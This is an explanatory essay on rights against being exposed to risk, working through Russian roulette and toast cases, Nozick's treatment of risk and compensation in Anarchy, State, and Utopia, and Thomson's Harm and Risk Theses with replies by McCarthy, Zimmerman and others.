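# Rights against being endangered: how non-consequentialist ethics handles risk

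## Why do acts that only might harm trouble a theory of rights?

The ethics of risk imposition, a fairly young part of moral philosophy, concerns when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. Philosophers built most theories of rights and duties around acts with known results, such as killing, stealing and breaking promises. They tended to leave chance to decision theory, the study of rational choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) notes. But most of what people do to one another only might cause harm. Driving, cooking and keeping a dog all carry some chance of injuring somebody, and nobody knows beforehand when an injury will happen.

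Two cases show the difficulty. In the first, someone loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping housemate's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not go off, and the housemate never learns of it and carries on as before. In the second, someone makes toast. Toasters occasionally start fires and fires spread, so there is some chance that making this slice will kill the person next door. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, puts that chance in the order of one in billions, counting only a fire that the toasting itself would cause. Most people judge that the person with the gun has wronged the housemate and the person making toast has wronged nobody.

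The roulette case is one of pure risk imposition, the moral philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's term for exposing someone to a chance of harm when no harm, fear or disruption results. If the player confessed the next morning, the victim might panic, buy a lock or move out, and those would be harms of a familiar kind. But they would be incidental to the case, as Bowen (2022) points out in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*. The judgment that the player did wrong does not depend on them.

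Smith lists several signs that the player has infringed a right and not merely behaved badly. No amount of enjoyment, the player's or an audience's, could justify pulling the trigger. The sleeper or a bystander could have used force to prevent it, even extreme force. The state could also punish the player, perhaps severely. These signs are only evidence, which further facts could overturn. Making toast shows none of them. Wanting toast is reason enough to make it, and a neighbour who broke down the door to stop it would be in the wrong.

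But it is unclear which right the player infringed. A right not to be harmed by others does not seem to cover the case. On the account of harm that Bowen adopts, an event harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, and the sleeper is no worse off. Some philosophers reply that bearing a risk is itself a harm, but Bowen denies this. A right against being exposed to risk does cover the case, but it also covers the toast.

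### Rights and their infringement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism defines it as the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on its consequences. Non-consequentialists, often called deontologists, think it also matters how an act treats the people it affects. Their usual example is killing an innocent person to bring about a better result. A simple consequentialist has to allow this if the result is good enough, but a non-consequentialist can say it is wrong because it violates the victim's rights.

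Consequentialists can believe in rights, as John Stuart Mill did. He thought society should protect people's rights because doing so promotes the general welfare. The alternative is to base rights on what a person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* illustrates this approach with the philosopher Warren Quinn's view. Someone's body and mind make up who they are, so it is fitting that they have the main say over what others do to them, whether or not that produces the most welfare. Risk is most awkward for this second kind of right, because its defenders cannot settle a hard case by asking which rule would have the best results.

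The kind of right at issue is a claim-right, or claim. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) gave the standard analysis: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The duty may be to refrain from something, as when a child's claim against abuse matches everyone else's duty not to abuse that child. Some wrong acts wrong nobody in particular, but breaching a duty of this kind wrongs the claim's holder, because the duty is owed to that person. It seems to most people that the roulette wrongs the sleeper in this way, giving the sleeper a complaint that nobody else has.

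Acting against a right is sometimes permissible. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, imagines someone who needs a small amount of a drug to stay alive. The only supply belongs to a person who has plenty and is on vacation. Taking the drug is clearly permissible. It would be impermissible if the owner needed that drug to survive, or if the taker wanted it only for the sort of pleasure a glass of wine gives. Even when taking the drug is permissible, the taker has a duty to compensate the owner afterwards.

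Philosophers say that to infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate a right is to infringe it without sufficient justification. The person who takes the drug infringes the owner's right without violating it. An absolute right is one that nobody may ever infringe, whatever good would result, while a defeasible right is one that people may infringe for a strong enough reason.

Someone who wants to keep all rights absolute could redescribe the case in two ways, and McCarthy rejects both. The first is to say that the owner only ever had a right that nobody take the drug *impermissibly*. This keeps the right absolute, but the right cannot explain why taking the drug is or isn't permissible, because it is defined in terms of what is permissible. The second is to write the exceptions into the right, so that nobody may take the drug unless a life depends on it, the owner can spare it,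 and so on. But then the taker has infringed no right, and it is hard to see why the taker owes the owner anything. McCarthy takes this argument from Thomson, who holds that the debt arises because the taker infringed the owner's right.

The argument looks strong for property rights, but it leaves open whether some graver right is absolute. Alan Gewirth defended an absolute right of all persons not to be made the victim of a homicidal project, though anyone who would kill one person to save a billion must disagree. The drug case also shows that whether an act is permissible and whether someone has a right against it are separate questions. The neighbour making toast surely acts permissibly, but it doesn't follow that the person next door has no right in the matter.

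### Risk, and whose probability

"Risk" has several technical meanings, and two of them matter here. It can mean the probability that a harm will occur, or the expected harm, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. The second meaning became standard in risk analysis only after an American study of reactor safety used it in 1975. In McCarthy's example, a 0.1 probability of a ten-unit harm is an expected harm of 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit. A 0.01 probability of a hundred-unit harm and the certainty of a one-unit harm have the same expected harm, though the three probabilities differ greatly.

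Both meanings rely on a probability, and people with different information will assign different ones. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, separates two standards. Objective permissibility depends on all the morally relevant facts, including those the agent could not have known. Subjective permissibility depends on the evidence available to the agent at the time. Most talk of risk is irrelevant by the objective standard, since the chamber was empty and the gun was not going to fire. Risk matters mainly for agents who do not know how things will turn out.

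The probability of harm can be defined in more than one way. A frequentist identifies the probability of an event with how often events of its type occur in some relevant class of cases. If people in a country walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and 365 serious accidents result, an hour's walk has a one-in-a-million probability of causing serious harm, even if nobody has collected the figures. A subjectivist identifies probability with a degree of belief, or credence. But a reckless owner may be quite sure that a vicious dog is harmless, and that confidence should not make the walk count as any safer morally. Burri therefore uses the credence that a conscientious and statistically competent reasoner would form from the available evidence.

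Whether an act infringes a right against risk can depend on whether such rights follow objective chance or the agent's evidence. Suppose the revolver had a broken firing pin and the player had no way of knowing. The objective chance of death was zero, but on the player's evidence it was one in six. Most people would still condemn the act. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, reports broad agreement that imposing a risk can be wrong even when the objective risk is zero. Now suppose the neighbour's toaster has a hidden fault that makes a fire quite likely. Making breakfast then infringes a serious right if rights against risk follow objective chance, but not if they follow the agent's evidence.

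The evidence-based answer seems better for judging conduct, since people can act only on what they have reason to believe. But it raises a problem for a theory of rights. A right is supposed to protect its holder, so it is odd for the infringement of the sleeper's right to depend on what someone else had reason to think about a firing pin. McCarthy assumes that expected rather than actual consequences bear on whether an act is permissible, but concedes that there is a lot to be said for the other view.

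### From certain outcomes to uncertain ones

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the general difficulty the causal dilution problem. The problem is how to extend a moral theory's judgments about acts with settled outcomes to acts that might lead to any of several outcomes.

A consequentialist could judge a risky act by its actual outcome. In Hansson's example, an engineer has to decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. The engineer does nothing and the bridge holds. If only actual consequences count, the engineer acted rightly, which few people would accept. Nor could anyone have used that standard to make the decision before the outcome was known.

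Consequentialists usually compare acts by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add up the results, and choose an act whose total is at least as high as that of any alternative. Hansson presents the main argument for this method with a choice about seat belts. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory belts and 400 with optional ones, then making belts compulsory will, over many journeys, save about a hundred people a year. The argument relies on large numbers of cases, so it is much weaker for a choice made only once, or for a disaster so great that nothing could offset it.

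Expected value can also give unattractive answers. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairer, who will then have a 0.9 probability of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 residents a 0.001 probability of dying. Sending the repairer means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so expected value requires sending the repairer. Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse, because it would be unfair to the repairer and would infringe their rights. Still, the method gives an answer whenever someone can supply the values and probabilities.

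It also sorts the opening pair correctly. The expected harm is one-sixth of a death for the roulette. If it is a billionth of a death for the toast, the roulette is nearly 170 million times worse, and a player's amusement comes nowhere near justifying it. But on this reckoning the two acts differ only in degree. If enough people enjoyed the spectacle, their combined pleasure would justify pulling the trigger, yet most people think no amount of pleasure could do that.

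A rule such as "do not kill" offers nothing comparable to multiply. A tenth of a badness is a smaller badness, whereas a tenth of a prohibition has no obvious meaning. Someone who wants to apply the rule to risky acts can try several readings:

- The rule covers only acts that do kill. Then it has nothing to say against the lucky roulette player, and a person deciding what to do often cannot tell whether it applies.
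- The rule covers every act that raises the probability of a death, however slightly. Then it forbids driving through a town where anyone lives, and it forbids the toast.
- The rule covers acts above some level of probability. Then somebody has to say where the level lies, and "do not kill" contains no hint of a number.

Robert Nozick raised the same question about rights in 1974, when he asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be for the risk itself to violate rights. For duties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, any reasonable line between permissible and impermissible risks will probably have to depend on probabilities or the size of the benefits, which a theory of duties does not itself supply.

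A theory of rights may need to account for more than probability. The same encyclopedia entry compares throwing a brick from a high building at a person below with throwing one without checking whether anyone is there. These acts differ in intention and care, which a calculation of outcomes does not obviously capture. So a non-consequentialist has reason not to adopt expected value wholesale, even though it would account for probability.

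### What a theory of rights has to explain

Defenders of rights could say that the morality of risk lies outside their theory, since plenty of wrong acts infringe nobody's rights. McCarthy thinks this would be a serious loss, because the facts that need explaining concern the things rights are meant to protect.

The most basic of these facts is that some risks are permissible and others are not. People may drive past a house, but they may not expose its occupants to high levels of radiation for no particular reason. A theory of rights should explain the difference and give plausible answers about the many cases in between.

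A theory of rights has to explain why some risks require consent and others don't. A researcher may expose someone to radiation if that person consents, but not if they refuse. Yet nobody needs every pedestrian's permission to drive to work. If such risks required consent, Hansson observes, any resident could veto every car in town and every neighbour's coal heating.

Luck still affects who owes compensation. Suppose two drivers take the same bend at the same reckless speed, and one hits a cyclist while the other misses one by a metre. If expected consequences determine what is permissible, the two drivers acted equally wrongly, but ordinarily only the first owes compensation. Anyone who thinks the wrong lies in imposing the risk must explain why the duty to compensate so often depends on whether someone was injured.

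A theory of rights must also explain why a bystander may use force to knock the revolver out of the roulette player's hand, but not to stop a neighbour from lighting a gas stove. The wrongness of the roulette does not fully explain the difference, since rudeness is also wrong and nobody may use force to prevent it. McCarthy suggests that force is appropriate only against impermissible infringements of rights, and says almost the same of punishment by the state. The force must also be proportionate, and Bowen notes that most theories of defence judge this by the harm the force averts. When the chamber is empty, there is no harm to avert, so anyone who thinks the bystander may strike the player needs another way to judge how much force is proportionate.

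## How does risk threaten Nozick's natural-rights theory?

Natural rights are rights that people have independently of any law or agreement. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) builds a libertarian political philosophy on them. He argues that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Rights are side constraints, which means they limit what anyone may do to a person, even for the sake of a better result. Nozick pictures each person's rights as a line around an area of moral space. An act that enters this area is a boundary crossing, which is permissible if the person consents.

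Risk comes up in the book's answer to anarchists, who think every state violates rights by forcibly stopping people from arranging their own protection. Nozick starts from John Locke's state of nature, in which people have rights but no government. They would hire private protective agencies, and one agency would come to dominate each area. A few "independents" would hire nobody and punish wrongdoers themselves.

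Suppose an independent consults tea leaves, concludes that one of the agency's clients is a thief, and sets out to punish the client. The independent has a right to do this if the client is guilty but violates the client's rights if not, and the agency doesn't know which is true. It could wait and punish the independent for any mistake, but by then the client might be dead. So it wants to stop the independent in advance, on the ground that reading tea leaves is too likely to get innocent people punished. It may do so only if a risk of violating a right can justify force. Nozick therefore needs some account of risk to show that the agency can rightfully control how others use force, and so count as a state.

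### The penny argument

A natural proposal is to set a cutoff for the probability of harm, either the same for all harms or lower for worse ones. Nozick considers a version in which an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm to them reaches a specified value, the same for all acts.

It is difficult to choose a value for the cutoff. A certain harm has a probability of one, so the cutoff applies to it too and can't be higher than the smallest certain harm that violates a right. That harm is very small, because the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights.

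This puts the cutoff very low, as some illustrative figures (not Nozick's) show. Suppose a death counts as a loss of $10 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of death is then an expected loss of 0.000000001 × $10,000,000 = $0.01, the same as a stolen cent. If stealing a cent violates a right, so does making toast when the chance of killing the neighbour is one in a billion. Raising the cutoff to $10 would allow any risk of death below one in a million, but it would also allow a thief to take $9.99. Valuing a life differently changes the figures but not the problem. If a death counts as a loss of $1 million, a stolen cent is equivalent to a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of death.

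A defender of natural rights could use two standards, so that any theft violates a right but a risk does so only above $10. The defender would then have to explain why the figure is $10, and Nozick finds it hard to imagine a principled answer within the tradition. In a footnote, he allows that something other than probability might mark the line, but says that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of that kind. The argument is a problem for people who want rights to be both strict and exact, as natural-rights theorists usually do, but not for someone who thinks that very small thefts violate no rights.

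### Three policies for a risky act

Nozick then asks what people in a state of nature may do about a risky act if no theory has drawn the line. There are three possibilities:

- **Prohibition.** Others may forbid the act and punish it, even if the actor pays for any damage or no damage occurs.
- **Paying the injured.** Anyone may perform the act, provided they compensate the people whose boundaries it actually crosses.
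- **Paying the exposed.** Anyone may perform the act, provided they compensate everyone who bears the risk, injured or not.

Compensation here means full compensation, which leaves a person no worse off than if the act had never happened.

Residents can convert either payment policy into the other. Suppose a factory gives each of a million residents a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 million loss. If the factory pays everyone it exposes to the risk, each resident receives $10. The residents can pool this money and give it to whoever is injured, which on average is one person. The pool does depend on few residents being injured at once. If the factory instead pays only the injured, each resident has a claim to $10 million that is payable only if the loss occurs. A resident can sell that claim to a company, which would offer up to $10 for it. Either way, the factory expects to pay $10 million.

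Death is a problem for both. No payment after the event benefits the victim, and Nozick sees obvious flaws in giving the money to relatives or a favourite charity, or spending it on the upkeep of the grave. Selling the claim beforehand benefits the person while they are alive, and people might accept the arrangement in advance. But it doesn't make up for an actual victim's loss, and it pays many people who never come to harm.

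If nobody can compensate the dead, the next best policy seems to be paying everyone exposed to the risk. But the transaction costs would be enormous, because somebody would have to find all those people, measure each one's risk, set a price and make the payments for every car journey and every lit stove. Charles Fried's suggestion that people swap permission to impose normal risks would avoid these costs, though a child killed by such a risk has gained little from the swap. It is also unclear what a payment for exposure would be for. Nozick says the policy is plausible if exposing someone to a risk is itself a boundary crossing, perhaps because it frightens them, but the sleeping victim of Russian roulette isn't frightened.

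That leaves prohibition, which is easy to defend for the roulette but not for the toast.

### Fear and the cost of asking

Since full compensation leaves people no worse off, it is not obvious why any act should be prohibited rather than allowed on condition that the victim is compensated. Nozick's most original answer is that people fear some acts even when they expect to be compensated. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger tells that person that he may break their arm next month and will pay $2,000 if he does, they will spend the month afraid. The attacker could compensate his victim for the fear as well as the injury, but nobody would compensate the other people who feared an attack and were never attacked. The public therefore has an interest in banning assault, and less interest in banning people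 from taking a car and paying for it afterwards, which people don't dread in the same way.

Another argument appeals to fairness. Suppose an owner would accept $100 for the use of something and another person would pay up to $500. If they bargained, they would settle on a price in between. If the other person instead takes it and then pays $100, he keeps the whole $400 gain.

Both arguments favour asking for consent first, but that isn't always possible. A driver can't know beforehand which pedestrian to ask, and finding out who might be affected can cost more than the act is worth. Punishing people whenever they cross a boundary without consent, even by accident, would also make ordinary life very insecure. Nozick is therefore willing to let people cross some boundaries and compensate the victims afterwards, if the act isn't one that people fear and asking first would be too costly. He leaves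 open how large the act's benefits must be.

Fear seems to explain only part of what is wrong with the roulette. It can explain why even a secret game is wrong, because people who knew that their society allowed such games would be uneasy. But this unease gives everyone a reason to want a ban, and doesn't explain why the sleeper has a complaint that nobody else has. Nozick also gives the example of an independent who uses a very unreliable method once every ten years. He would alarm hardly anyone, yet others may surely stop him. And if people who grew up among random attacks learned to tolerate them, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why assault is wrong.

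The argument faces a different problem when many people each do something almost harmless. If 10,000 furnaces each give every resident a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, no single furnace is worth worrying about, but together they kill about one resident in a hundred each year. Banning all of them would be needlessly strict, since a smaller number could run safely, but then somebody has to choose which ones. A society might allow mines and trains because they are valuable, while banning Russian roulette played with enough chambers to be no more dangerous.

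In a state of nature nobody has the authority to decide whose furnace goes out. Nozick holds that a group has only the rights its members bring to it, and no individual has that right. The owners could agree among themselves to cut back, but each would do better by staying out of the agreement while the others kept to it.

Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis that Thomson supervised, thinks the mistake is to treat each risky act as an isolated event between one person who creates a risk and another who bears it. In ordinary life everyone does both. Rabinowitz would instead judge public rules for a whole area by how close compliance with them comes to achieving a specified result, and would probably use democratic procedures to decide who makes the rules. A Nozickean can reply that people don't acquire a right to restrict their neighbours by outvoting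 them. This is a fair challenge to democratic authority, but it doesn't solve the problem that the furnaces raise for Nozick's theory.

### Paying people not to take risks

Even where compensating the injured is the right policy, some people have neither savings nor insurance to pay with. If they are allowed to act anyway, the people they injure go uncompensated, but if others may stop them, some people will be punished for acts that never hurt anyone. Nozick's example is a driver with epilepsy. Any one of these drivers might go a lifetime without an accident, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. In a society that depends on cars, a driving ban is a serious burden.

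Nozick responds with the principle of compensation. People who forbid others to do things that only might cause harm must compensate them for the disadvantages this imposes. The principle has several limits:

- It covers only disadvantages relative to the normal situation. A manufacturer who may not use a dangerous but very profitable process can earn a living in other ways and gets nothing, as presumably would an AI company in the same position.
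- It doesn't cover the roulette player, whom anyone may stop in self-defence without paying. Nozick does concede that someone who could enjoy nothing except playing it with a 100,000-chamber gun might have a claim.
- It covers only the extra cost. If the epileptic would have spent $6,000 a year on a car and now needs $9,000 for taxis, the people who imposed the ban owe $3,000.

One objection is that people either have a right to forbid a risky act, and so owe no compensation, or have no such right, and so should stop interfering. Nozick replies that their right to forbid it may depend on their paying compensation. They also don't need to bargain for the risk-taker's consent, because someone who pays another person not to endanger them gets nothing they would lack if that person had left them alone. Nozick compares this with paying a blackmailer for silence, and concludes that the person who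 gives up the risky act shouldn't profit from doing so.

The principle also discourages excessive bans. If a ban benefits the people it protects less than it burdens the people it restricts, the protected group won't be willing to pay for it. This is sensible, but it settles which risks to allow by comparing gains with losses, as a consequentialist would. The principle also doesn't supply the missing cutoff, because Nozick applies it to risks that are already serious enough to justify a ban.

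Nozick then applies this principle to the independents. The dominant agency may stop them from using unreliable methods on its clients. But independents who can't punish clients can't deter them, which is a serious disadvantage. The cheapest way for the agency to compensate them is to protect them against those clients. The agency then has something close to a monopoly on force and protects nearly everyone in its area. On Nozick's account, it has in effect become a minimal state without violating anyone's rights.

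### Pollution and the price of a right

Pollution tests whether this approach leaves rights as strong as Nozick first made them. Smoke that drifts onto a neighbour's land actually crosses a boundary rather than just risking it, so a strict right seems to forbid every chimney. Peter Railton pressed this difficulty for Lockean theories in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985). Nozick agrees that banning all pollution would exclude too much. He would allow pollution when its benefits exceed its costs, and have those who benefit compensate those who suffer. An airport, for example, might pay to soundproof nearby houses and compensate the owners for their lost value. If a polluter costs every American twenty cents, nobody will sue, although the total comes to tens of millions of dollars, so Nozick suggests letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public.

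Critics can object that this reduces a right to a claim to compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains the problem using the legal distinction between property rules and liability rules. Under a property rule, others need the owner's permission to use something, while a liability rule lets them use it without permission as long as they pay. Nozick's chapter on risk seems to protect rights only with liability rules, but his argument against redistribution later in the book needs property rules. Nozick himself says that a system that lets people cross boundaries as long as they pay compensation uses people as means.

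The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the best defence of letting people cross others' boundaries if they fully compensate them. On this view, the basic purpose of rights is to stop some people from imposing net losses on others, and a fully compensated person has no net loss. Where compensation is impossible or impractical, nobody may cross a boundary without consent. Rights against killing are therefore stricter than rights against noise.

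This works quite well for known harms, but a small chance of death revives the original problem. Nobody can compensate the person who dies, and paying everyone exposed is impractical. By the same reasoning, even the slightest risk of killing someone requires consent. A factory could pay for dirtying its neighbours' washing, but if its smoke had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one of them, it would have to shut down or get that neighbour's permission.

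### Does compensation do any work?

Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, objects to the last step of Nozick's argument, in which the agency compensates independents and becomes a state. Nozick's text can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the agency stops all independents from punishing its clients, including those with reliable methods. Compensation then matters, but the agency is restricting careful people because others are careless, and it compensates them with permission to use its own procedures, which is what it wanted them to do anyway. On the second reading, the agency stops only unreliable methods. Varden thinks nobody has a right to use those, so the agency owes the independents nothing, and Nozick has no argument left for extending protection to them.

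A Nozickean should probably take the second reading and hold that the agency does owe compensation. Independents who can't punish anyone are in a similar position to the epileptic, who has no unconditional right to drive dangerously but is still owed compensation because the driving ban is a heavy burden. This answers the charge that compensation is superfluous, if one accepts the principle of compensation, which Nozick admits to leaving "somewhat fuzzy".

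Varden also offers a repair, arguing that only a public authority can enforce rights without imposing a personal choice on everyone else. Reasonable people disagree about how much proof of guilt is enough, and natural law doesn't settle the matter. The same could be said of acceptable levels of risk, where reasonable people disagree at least as much. But under this repair, individuals would no longer have a natural right to enforce their own rights, which is the starting point of Nozick's theory.

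### The anarchist's line

Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, divides Nozick's derivation of the state into three stages: protection agencies form, one becomes dominant, and it restricts and compensates the independents who haven't joined. Warren argues that every stage fails if the derivation is meant to show that a state *would* arise this way, since specialised firms and a stable competitive market seem at least as likely. If it is meant to show only that a state *could* arise without violating rights, Warren accepts the first two stages but still rejects the third because of its assumptions about risk and compensation.

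Warren develops a complaint by the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard, who said that once fear of risky activities justifies force, "the sky is the limit". Nozick lets the agency block methods whose reliability is merely unknown, which Warren thinks could excuse a great deal of coercion. Independents remain under the restriction even if they refuse the compensation. Warren would allow force only against aggression. A homeowner may use force against an armed robber who is breaking in, because the robber has begun to cross a boundary, but nobody may use force against known robbers meeting for pizza, who have only made a crossing more likely.

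One reply is that self-defence always involves probabilities, since the robber's gun might be a toy. Warren answers that uncertainty about whether someone is attacking is different from a chance that a peaceful act will cause harm. That distinction seems right, but a Nozickean has two better replies. The first is that people who impose a ban must compensate those it disadvantages. This limits bans, but only weakly, since the compensation doesn't have to cover the whole loss. The second is that drawing the line at aggression leaves out most of the risks that need a rule. Warren acknowledges in a footnote that it wouldn't obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. A drunk driver isn't attacking anyone, but few people would accept that others must wait for a collision before stopping him.

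## Is there a right not to be endangered, or only a right not to be harmed?

Nozick never decided whether exposing someone to a risk is itself a boundary crossing. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, mostly thinks it isn't. She accepts what she calls the Harm Thesis, that people have claims against others causing them harm, but she doubts that they have a further claim against being put at risk. If she is right, the roulette player acted wrongly but did not infringe any of the sleeper's rights.

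Thomson's claim against harm is strict. Suppose a man comes home every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. One evening, through a series of unpredictable coincidences, flipping the switch badly burns his neighbour. Nobody would blame him, but Thomson holds that he infringed the neighbour's claim. He would clearly have infringed it if he had known what the switch would do and flipped it anyway. Now imagine onlookers who do know. It would be odd for them to tell him that flipping the switch will violate his neighbour's right if they explain the danger, but not if they keep quiet. Thomson concludes that whether he infringes the claim doesn't depend on what he knows. She uses "ought" in the same objective way, so he ought not to have flipped the switch, although he wasn't at fault.

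This fits the idea that a right protects its holder, whatever other people have reason to believe. But a claim that depends on results can't explain what is wrong with a dangerous act that happens to hurt nobody.

### The log in the highway

In Thomson's main example, a man clearing his land throws a log into the highway, not caring where it ends up. If a walker trips over it and breaks an arm, the man has infringed the walker's claim against being harmed. Thomson is interested in the version where the walker sees the log in time and is unharmed. The man still seems to have acted wrongly. The simplest explanation would be the Risk Thesis, which says that people have claims against others' imposing any risk of harm on them. Thomson says it would be a boon to moral theory if this were true.

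One quick way to defend the Risk Thesis is to say that bearing a risk is itself a harm, as the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein does. Thomson replies that people may well prefer a bruise to a small chance of death, but that this preference doesn't make the chance a harm.

Thomson then asks whose claim the man infringed. The walker passes along the highway every morning, and a few other residents use it now and then. Someone else was in Hong Kong that day but might have changed his plans, flown in, walked along the highway and tripped over the log. If imposing any risk at all infringes a claim, the man infringed that person's claim too, along with the claim of everyone else in the universe who could have got there. Thomson would prefer a theory of rights without this implication.

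The High-Risk Thesis, that people have a claim only against risks above some threshold, would leave out the man in Hong Kong. It is hard to say where the threshold should be, and Thomson also objects that the log's risk has no size to compare with it. In Russian roulette there is one harm, death, and its probability is the number of bullets divided by the number of chambers. But a walker who trips might get a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck. She argues that because there is no such thing as *the* harm that the man risked, the risk has no size.

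This seems too hasty. When an act risks several harms, McCarthy adds up their expected harms. Suppose the log gives the walker a one-in-100 chance of a bruise, a one-in-1,000 chance of a broken arm and a one-in-a-million chance of death, and that these count as 1, 50 and 100,000 units of harm. The total expected harm is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.16 units, most of which comes from the least likely outcome. Real figures would be hard to find, but that is a problem of measurement.

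A better reason to doubt that the risk has a definite size is that the probability of a harm depends on how one describes the person who might suffer it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In a 2018 review for the online legal journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Kenneth Simons gives the example of someone's chance of dying in a car crash. The figure may differ depending on whether he is described as an American man, an actor born in Indiana or a regular smoker, though one person could be all three. The walker could likewise be described as someone who uses the road daily, watches his feet or has poor eyesight.

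In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the philosopher and legal scholar John Oberdiek proposes that people describe risks in whatever way they could justify to those who bear them, which means using the gravest description. For example, a mine owner in West Virginia should consider the risk to miners, not the lower risk to everyone who lives in coal country. In his review of the book, Simons agrees about this case but asks whether the owner should use the still higher risk to inattentive miners, or to miners in poor health.

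The reference class problem affects any theory that relies on probabilities, so it isn't a special objection to rights against risk. It makes little difference to the roulette case, where the harm and its probability are both fairly clear. The log case therefore gives us a reason to doubt that there is a right against *every* risk, but little reason to deny that the sleeper has a right against this one.

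### Wrong without a claim

Thomson explains the roulette without any such right. She says it was wrong because the player imposed a high risk of harm and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. She had already argued that a good chance of benefiting people can help make an act permissible, even if the benefit never arrives. She sees no reason why a good chance of harming someone shouldn't likewise help make an act wrong.

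The log case needs a different explanation, because even the daily walker wasn't very likely to be hurt. Thomson thinks the crucial fact is that dumping logs in the highway is illegal. The law exists partly because everyone would be in much more danger if people were generally free to dump logs there. If the town had instead set aside a little-used stretch of highway for debris, there would be nothing wrong with throwing a log there, even if the walker chose to go that way every morning.

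This is plausible for a town with a highway code, but less so for a place with no laws. Someone there who scattered logs across a well-used path, not caring who came along, would still seem to treat the walkers badly. Thomson could answer that this is a fault in the person rather than a wrong act, since she distinguishes the two.

Thomson thinks an act can be wrong even if the agent had no way of knowing it, and she applies this to near misses. Suppose a man flips a switch and, through a series of coincidences, causes a small flash of lightning in the house next door, but the neighbour isn't in its path. If the coincidences were already in place when the man reached for the switch, then on Thomson's view he imposed a high risk and acted wrongly, though he couldn't have known it.

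That verdict creates a problem for Thomson's account of Russian roulette. If existing facts determine the size of a risk, a player whose revolver has a broken firing pin imposes no risk, and her account no longer explains why pulling the trigger is wrong. To keep that explanation, she seems to need a probability based on the player's evidence, which the rest of her theory avoids.

### The stove

Thomson had worried about the same issue in an earlier essay, "Imposing Risks" (1986). In her example, she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She claimed both that she ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible to turn on the stove. Saying both is appealing because the neighbour died, yet she did nothing out of the ordinary.

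Zimmerman, in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), argues that it cannot be true both that the cook was permitted to turn on the stove and that she ought not to have caused the death. She caused the death by turning on the stove. If she ought not to have caused it, and could have avoided causing it only by leaving the stove off, it is hard to see how she was free to turn the stove on. Zimmerman holds that she was permitted to, and so rejects the second claim.

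One can also give up the other claim, as Thomson seems to do in *The Realm of Rights*, where she says that the man ought not to have flipped his light switch. By the same reasoning, the cook ought not to have turned on the stove. Both positions are consistent, and the choice between them depends on whether facts that nobody could have known can determine what a person ought to do.

Zimmerman thinks they can't. A review of his later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that he is interested in the "ought" that a conscientious person uses when deciding what to do. Such a person rules out any option she believes she is obliged not to take. A cook can't rule out using the stove on the basis of a danger she has no way of discovering.

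This view of obligation has implications for rights. According to *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a description of a Stockholm University research project, Zimmerman holds that people have claims against being put at risk, and that the strength of a claim depends on the size of the harm and its probability. On that view, the neighbour had only a very weak claim against the cook using the stove, even though using it turned out to be fatal. Thomson's view gives the neighbour a much stronger claim, but has the drawback of implying that the cook acted wrongly.

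People's feelings after an accident might seem to support Thomson's view. The philosopher Bernard Williams noticed that people feel acute regret for harms they caused through no fault of their own. The man who burned his neighbour will lie awake, while someone who reads about the accident in a newspaper will only think it sad. Perhaps the man's regret is fitting because he infringed a claim.

Thomson finds this idea attractive but doesn't rely on it. She imagines that someone leaves a baby on her doorstep on a very cold night. She goes to bed early, unaware of the baby, and finds it dead in the morning. Her regret would be just as fitting as the man's, but on her view she infringed no claim, because nobody has a claim to be saved. Someone who nearly burned a neighbour might also shudder about it for years. Thomson thinks these people regret not having done what they objectively ought to have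 done, whether or not anyone had a claim that they do it. If so, their regret can't show whether rights protect people against harm, against risk or against both.

### What a right against risk would explain

McCarthy defends the Risk Thesis by arguing that it is part of the best explanation of judgments that most people accept. Two people could agree about which acts are permissible in every possible situation and still disagree about which rights people have. He would settle their dispute by comparing their theories as explanations, asking which is simpler, shows more of the structure behind the agreed judgments and has plausible implications in new cases.

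He even thinks that a right against risk makes a separate right against harm unnecessary. Someone who knowingly harms another imposes a risk of harm with a probability of one, so the Risk Thesis already covers such cases. If the two rights were separate, the injurer would seem to owe compensation twice for the same injury.

McCarthy's argument rests partly on consent. A right against risk would easily explain why a researcher may not expose people to radiation unless they agree. Someone may infringe a right only if the holder consents or the benefits are great enough, and the benefits of an ordinary experiment aren't great enough. He thinks people should usually ask for consent even when the benefits are great enough, unless asking would be too burdensome. This is why drivers don't have to ask everyone who lives along their route.

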